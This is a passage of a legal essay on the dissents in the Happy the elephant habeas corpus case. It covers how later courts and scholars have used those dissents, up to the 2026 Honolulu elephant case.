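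Wilson drew the same distinction, but it is harder to defend in Rivera's dissent. His test is how far a confinement departs from what an animal needs, and breeding can change those needs. Her test depends on autonomy, and selective breeding does not make a horse's behaviour any less self-determined. If captivity harms an autonomous being "by the mere fact" that it restricts bodily liberty, an autonomous horse suffers that harm too. DiFiore called the distinction "internally contradictory", and that criticism is largely right about Rivera's dissent.

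One possible defence is that liberty differs for a domesticated animal. A dog with a good home may be living much as it would choose to, so the home does not restrict it in the relevant sense. This defence might cover many pets but would not cover a hen in a cage, as Rivera admits with the phrase "at times comfortably".

### Release to a sanctuary

The majority held that habeas corpus generally requires immediate release, which the NhRP was not seeking for Happy. Rivera thought the majority had misread two of the court's own decisions.

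The first case involved a prisoner, Brown, who was serving a sentence of one day to life at Attica prison when the state moved him in 1957 to a hospital for insane prisoners. He said he was sane and challenged only the move, accepting that the state could hold him at Attica. Burke (1961), in *People ex rel. Brown v. Johnston*, held that Brown could use habeas corpus, and that courts should give relief "other than that of absolute discharge".

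In *People ex rel. Dawson v. Smith* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals refused the writ to another Attica prisoner, who wanted to leave a special housing unit where he faced 24 months of disciplinary confinement. The court distinguished Brown's case on the ground that the hospital was an institution "separate and different in nature" from the prison. Two judges dissented, arguing that 23 hours a day alone in a cell was also different in nature from ordinary imprisonment.

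Rivera cited *Dawson* for the rule that habeas corpus can be used to move a captive between institutions, though the prisoner in that case lost. Later courts have applied *Dawson* to limit the use of habeas corpus. In *People ex rel. Stephenson v New York City Dept. of Correction*, an appeals court converted a habeas petition into an ordinary challenge to an official decision, because the prisoner would have stayed in custody even if he won.

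Happy's request looks more like Brown's than Dawson's under the distinction the court drew in 1986. She would have gone from a zoo exhibit to a separate institution with open grassland, forest and water. DiFiore thought the two settings differed only slightly, but Wills reasonably objects that they differ in both degree and kind. DiFiore cited Brown's and Dawson's cases together but did not explain how they supported her.

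Brown's sentence authorised the state to hold him in a prison, and he argued that confining him in the hospital exceeded that authority. A court could therefore compare his confinement with a lawful one and send him back. Happy had no lawful confinement to return to, and no statute or sentence set limits that the zoo had exceeded. Brown's case removes the objection to transfer as a remedy, but Rivera still needed her argument from autonomy to show that the zoo was holding Happy unlawfully.

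Rivera also had to explain why an autonomous being should go to another enclosure. She answered that humans had made real freedom impossible by taking Happy from her herd as a calf and controlling her life for fifty years, but that a court could at least order "the most practical and humane alternative". She called the sanctuary the safest place for Happy, though the evidence conflicted most on this point. The zoo's veterinarian had warned against the move, and the sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants may not get along. Happy could not weigh that risk for herself, as a human prisoner can, so somebody had to weigh it for her. Rivera would have ordered the transfer without a hearing on the risk.

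### How the two dissents differ

Rivera was willing to skip that hearing because the disputed facts mattered less to her than to Wilson. He thought the confinement was unjust because of the suffering it caused Happy, which a trial judge would have to establish. Rivera objected to the captivity itself, and she thought the record already proved the one fact she needed, that Happy was autonomous.

Rivera did not weigh the zoo's and society's interests against Happy's, as Wilson would have. She accepted that people must sometimes hold others, human or animal, for "the safety and benefit of humans", but she required a justification and did not think amusement could be one. The zoo's elephant trainer had threatened Happy with a bullhook, a rod with a hook at one end, to make her play tug-of-war with a university football team. On conservation, Rivera wrote that people can learn about wildlife without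 confining autonomous animals, and that capturing Happy had reduced the wild population.

Wilson's own example of an elephant that might lose, one living with others at the San Diego safari park, shows the difference. If someone petitioned for that elephant, a judge applying Wilson's test would accept that it has the same mental abilities as Happy and then look at its surroundings. It has company and more room, though the 1,800 acres Wilson mentioned cover the whole park and the elephants have only part of it. Unless the petitioner could show serious suffering, the case might fail before a full hearing. If it got that far, the park could argue that its elephants still have value for education or conservation, whereas the Bronx Zoo was ending its elephant programme.

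Under Rivera's test, the elephant's companions and extra space would not defeat the claim, because it is as autonomous as Happy and people still keep it on display. The park would have to justify holding it, and her reply on conservation suggests she would be hard to persuade. But she also wrote that the writ depends on "the relief sought", and a move from a spacious park to a spacious sanctuary might change little in the elephant's daily life. To order the move, she would have to say that the purpose of a captivity matters as well as its conditions, which her dissent suggests but does not state. Keeping an elephant for its own good would then be acceptable, but keeping it for visitors would not.

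## How scholars and later courts have used the dissents

Writers who want stronger legal protection for animals tend to cite Wilson and Rivera together, despite their differences, because both argued that a right to liberty need not depend on species or on the ability to bear duties, and that judges may extend habeas corpus without waiting for a legislature. Before 2022, lawyers could find encouragement in Fahey's 2018 opinion and in a few remarks by trial judges, but Fahey had left the main question open. Prall describes the dissents as the first time judges of a high court had argued that an elephant can use habeas corpus.

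As authority they are still weak, since a court in another state need not follow even the majority in Happy's case.

Fahey now relies on the dissents. He had voted to hear Happy's appeal, but he reached the court's mandatory retirement age of 70 and left at the end of 2021, before the argument. If he had stayed and sided with the dissenters, Happy would still have lost by four votes to three. In October 2026 he filed a brief in Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court supporting Mari and Vaigai, who live at the Honolulu Zoo. Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, called the dissents "compelling" and argued that their principles apply "with equal force" to the two elephants.

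Like Rivera, he thinks the writ should depend on the nature of the captive, especially its autonomy. But he asks "at a minimum" for a hearing, which is what Wilson would have ordered. The combination makes sense in a brief because a judge can allow a hearing without agreeing that it is always wrong to hold an autonomous animal for display. It also postpones the question of whether the zoo's interests count, on which the two dissenters disagree.

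### Does a right to liberty make an elephant a person?

The NhRP asks courts to recognise animals as legal persons, but Wilson's dissent is hard to cite for that because he wrote that Happy was not a person and that the question of her personhood was irrelevant. Anyone who cites him in favour of personhood has to add the premise that a being with one enforceable right is a legal person.

In an October 2025 email to supporters, the Nonhuman Rights Project defined a legal person as "an entity with at least one legal right". By that definition, Wilson would have made Happy a legal person, whether or not he used the word.

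However, the definition also covers many other animals. If having any right makes an animal a legal person, the bald eagles in Wilson's example are legal persons today, and the dogs that New York's cruelty laws protect may be too. Personhood of this kind would do little for an elephant in a zoo, because the elephant would still need a judge to recognise a right to liberty.

A narrower definition works better, one that counts only rights someone can enforce in court on the holder's behalf. A law against shooting eagles gives eagles no such right, because the government prosecutes the hunter and nobody sues in the eagle's name. In a habeas case, the petitioner acts for the captive, who gets the remedy. Under this definition, a victory would have made Happy a person for one purpose, which is all the NhRP had asked for.

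Prall thinks that having one right is not enough to make an animal a legal person under any definition. He argues that scholars and advocates have used too simple an idea of personhood, and that this partly explains why they lose in court. He prefers the theory of Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher who treats personhood as a bundle of separate features, or "incidents". In this theory, a human infant is a "passive" legal person. It has basic rights and standing, so a court will hear a claim brought for it, but it has no duties. A right to liberty is one feature in the bundle, and an animal could hold it without being a person.

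This theory suits the dissents because, as Prall notes, both found a right to liberty regardless of whether Happy was a legal person. He proposes that courts and legislatures first recognise animals' rights to bodily integrity, to some degree of liberty and probably to life, and thinks personhood may follow. A judge who took this approach could rule for an elephant without having to define personhood.

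Other scholars would avoid the word for longer. Prall cites Maneesha Deckha, who proposes a new legal category of "beingness"; David Favre, who would treat animals as property that owns itself; and Angela Fernandez, who has considered a status between property and person. Wilson's dissent is easier for them to use than the NhRP's own argument because he would give an elephant a remedy without first reclassifying it. All three joined Liebman, Abate and colleagues in asking Michigan's Supreme Court to accept a brief in the NhRP's chimpanzee case (*Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief*, 2026).

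The dissents are harder to apply to anything without a body. Rivera tied the right to liberty to the body, writing of a "corporeal nonhuman animal". An advocate for the legal personhood of an artificial intelligence system could borrow the claim that rights do not depend on species or duties. But the rest of the reasoning concerns physical captivity, which is possible even for the ant in Wilson's example, and draws on decades of research into how elephants live and what confinement does to them. Software has no life in the wild to compare with its present one, and it is unclear what releasing it would mean.

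### What sympathetic scholars leave out

Scholars who admire the dissents rarely agree with everything in them. Wills doubts the exclusion of domesticated animals, for example, and Prall would replace Rivera's criterion of autonomy with sentience.

Prall's change makes DiFiore's fear of a ruling without limits more realistic. By Prall's count, humans use trillions of animals every year, most of them fish, and he thinks fish are probably sentient. He tries to limit the consequences by fitting each right to the animal's species and situation, so a fish would not necessarily have the same liberty as an elephant. But a judge worried about farms and pets would find Rivera's version safer.

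Readers disagree more sharply about the slavery cases. Some critics think it harmful to cite them even as evidence that the writ is flexible. They argue that a court that freed an enslaved man extended the writ to a new kind of captive only if he differed in kind from a free white man, and that this supposed difference was the slaveholders' own idea.

However, the cases can show flexibility without that idea, because they depend on a difference in legal status. James Somerset got the writ even though Virginia's law treated him as property.

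### Colorado, Michigan and Pennsylvania

The majority's ruling still stands in New York. In April 2023 the state Senate confirmed Wilson, Governor Kathy Hochul's nominee, as chief judge, replacing DiFiore, who had left the year before. The promotion may bring his dissent more readers, but it doesn't give the dissent more legal force, and he still has only one of the court's seven votes.

Courts elsewhere have paid more attention to the word "person" than either dissenter did. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. It held that the state's habeas statute covers only persons, and that an elephant is not a person however sophisticated its mind. Wilson could set the word aside because New York's statute governs only procedure. If a statute decides who may petition, neither Wilson's history of the common-law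 writ nor Rivera's evidence of autonomy helps the elephant's case.

Ackerman ruled against the seven Michigan chimpanzees and cited Wilson's dissent only to dispute its use as history. The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) then applied to the Michigan Supreme Court. In its press release, *Rights Group to Michigan's Highest Court* (2025), the NhRP pointed out that the case cited the opinions of Wilson, Rivera and Fahey.

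The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 17 July 2026, saying only that it was "not persuaded" that it should review the questions. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented but cited neither Wilson nor Rivera. The only New York animal case she cited was *Stanley*, a 2015 trial-court decision in which the judge refused the writ for two research chimpanzees but called efforts to win them rights "understandable".

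Welch nevertheless reached several of the same conclusions. The Court of Appeals had reasoned that chimpanzees cannot be persons because they cannot give up some of their liberty in return for legal protection. Welch answered, as Fahey and Wilson had, that this reasoning would exclude people who cannot make decisions because of age or infirmity. She also cited a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who argued that no classical social contract theorist had derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. John Locke, for example, thought people had natural rights before government existed.

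This is a stronger reply to the social contract argument than Wilson's because, on this reading, the theory never made liberty conditional on bearing duties. But it does not fully support the chimpanzees' case, since Locke wrote in the same part of his *Second Treatise* that the lower creatures exist for human use.

Welch also objected to the lower court's reliance on William Blackstone, who traced human ownership of animals to the Book of Genesis. She doubted that an eighteenth-century lawyer's reading of scripture was a sound basis for modern law, and she noted that the federal government had used the idea of dominion to justify conquering Native American nations. The lower court had also cited two nineteenth-century Michigan cases, one about hunting wild animals and one about owning dogs. She wrote that neither settled whether an owned animal can have the writ. Wilson had made a similar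 point about New York's property laws.

Welch called the evidence of chimpanzees' autonomy "seemingly undisputed". She retold the story of Bruno, a caged chimpanzee at a biomedical facility who had learned some American Sign Language. When a researcher asked Bruno his name, he signed "KEY OUT", then repeated it. The story suggests that a captive animal can ask to leave, and nobody had evidence of that kind for Happy. But it is one man's account of one conversation, and it cannot show what the seven chimpanzees in Michigan would choose.

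She went less far than either New York dissenter, because she wanted only to hear the appeal and "explore" whether the law should change. She closed by noting that the legislature could reconsider the state's animal welfare laws.

The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026), filed on 6 August, is based on Welch's opinion and names neither Wilson nor Rivera. To argue that judges should update the common law, it cites Michigan decisions, mainly *Montgomery v. Stephan* (1960), which let a wife sue for the loss of her husband's companionship after an injury. The common law had long given that claim to husbands alone, and the Michigan court dismissed the cases that followed Blackstone as "a monument to blind adherence to worn-out precedent". Wilson's dissent used *MacPherson* for the same purpose, but a Michigan judge has more reason to follow *Montgomery*.

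The Michigan Court of Appeals' opinion remains binding in Michigan unless the state's Supreme Court overturns it, and it has already had influence elsewhere. According to the NhRP's motion, an appeals court in Hawaiʻi relied on the opinion in January 2026, and lawyers cited it in opposing a petition on behalf of five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. The Allegheny County Court of Common Pleas dismissed the Pittsburgh petition in its *Order of Court* (2026), and the NhRP has appealed.

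### The Honolulu elephants

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) counts the Hawaiʻi case as only the third in which a state's highest court has agreed to hear arguments for an animal's right to liberty. The case concerns two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari, who has lived there since 1982, and Vaigai, who arrived in 1992. The NhRP filed a habeas petition for them in 2023, and a trial court dismissed it the next year. The state's Intermediate Court of Appeals agreed, holding that elephants are not "persons" under the habeas statute, according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026). The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court took up the case in June 2026 and heard argument on 9 November.

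The NhRP's argument there partly resembles both dissents. Its lawyer, Jake Davis, told the justices that leading scientists had established that the two elephants are autonomous, the fact that mattered most to Rivera. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that he also described a dirt floor that is hard on their joints and said that they cannot bathe. In New York, by contrast, the NhRP had told the trial court that conditions were irrelevant. Davis asked the justices to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing, a request that fits Wilson's dissent better than Rivera's.

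Wilson's test might be harder for Mari and Vaigai to pass than it was for Happy. Their enclosure covers 1.5 acres, only a little more than hers, but if the two elephants keep each other company, the zoo can argue that they do not suffer the isolation that troubled Wilson. The petition would then depend more on the lack of space and the state of the floor, though their company would make no difference under Rivera's test.

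Honolulu's lawyer, Patricia Sendao, called the request "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare". DiFiore had also used the word "sweeping", and the NhRP could use Wilson's reply to DiFiore here too. The statute may be a larger problem for the NhRP because it uses the word "person". The NhRP says it is using the common-law writ, so the justices may have to decide whether that writ extends further than the statute. They had not ruled by early December 2026.
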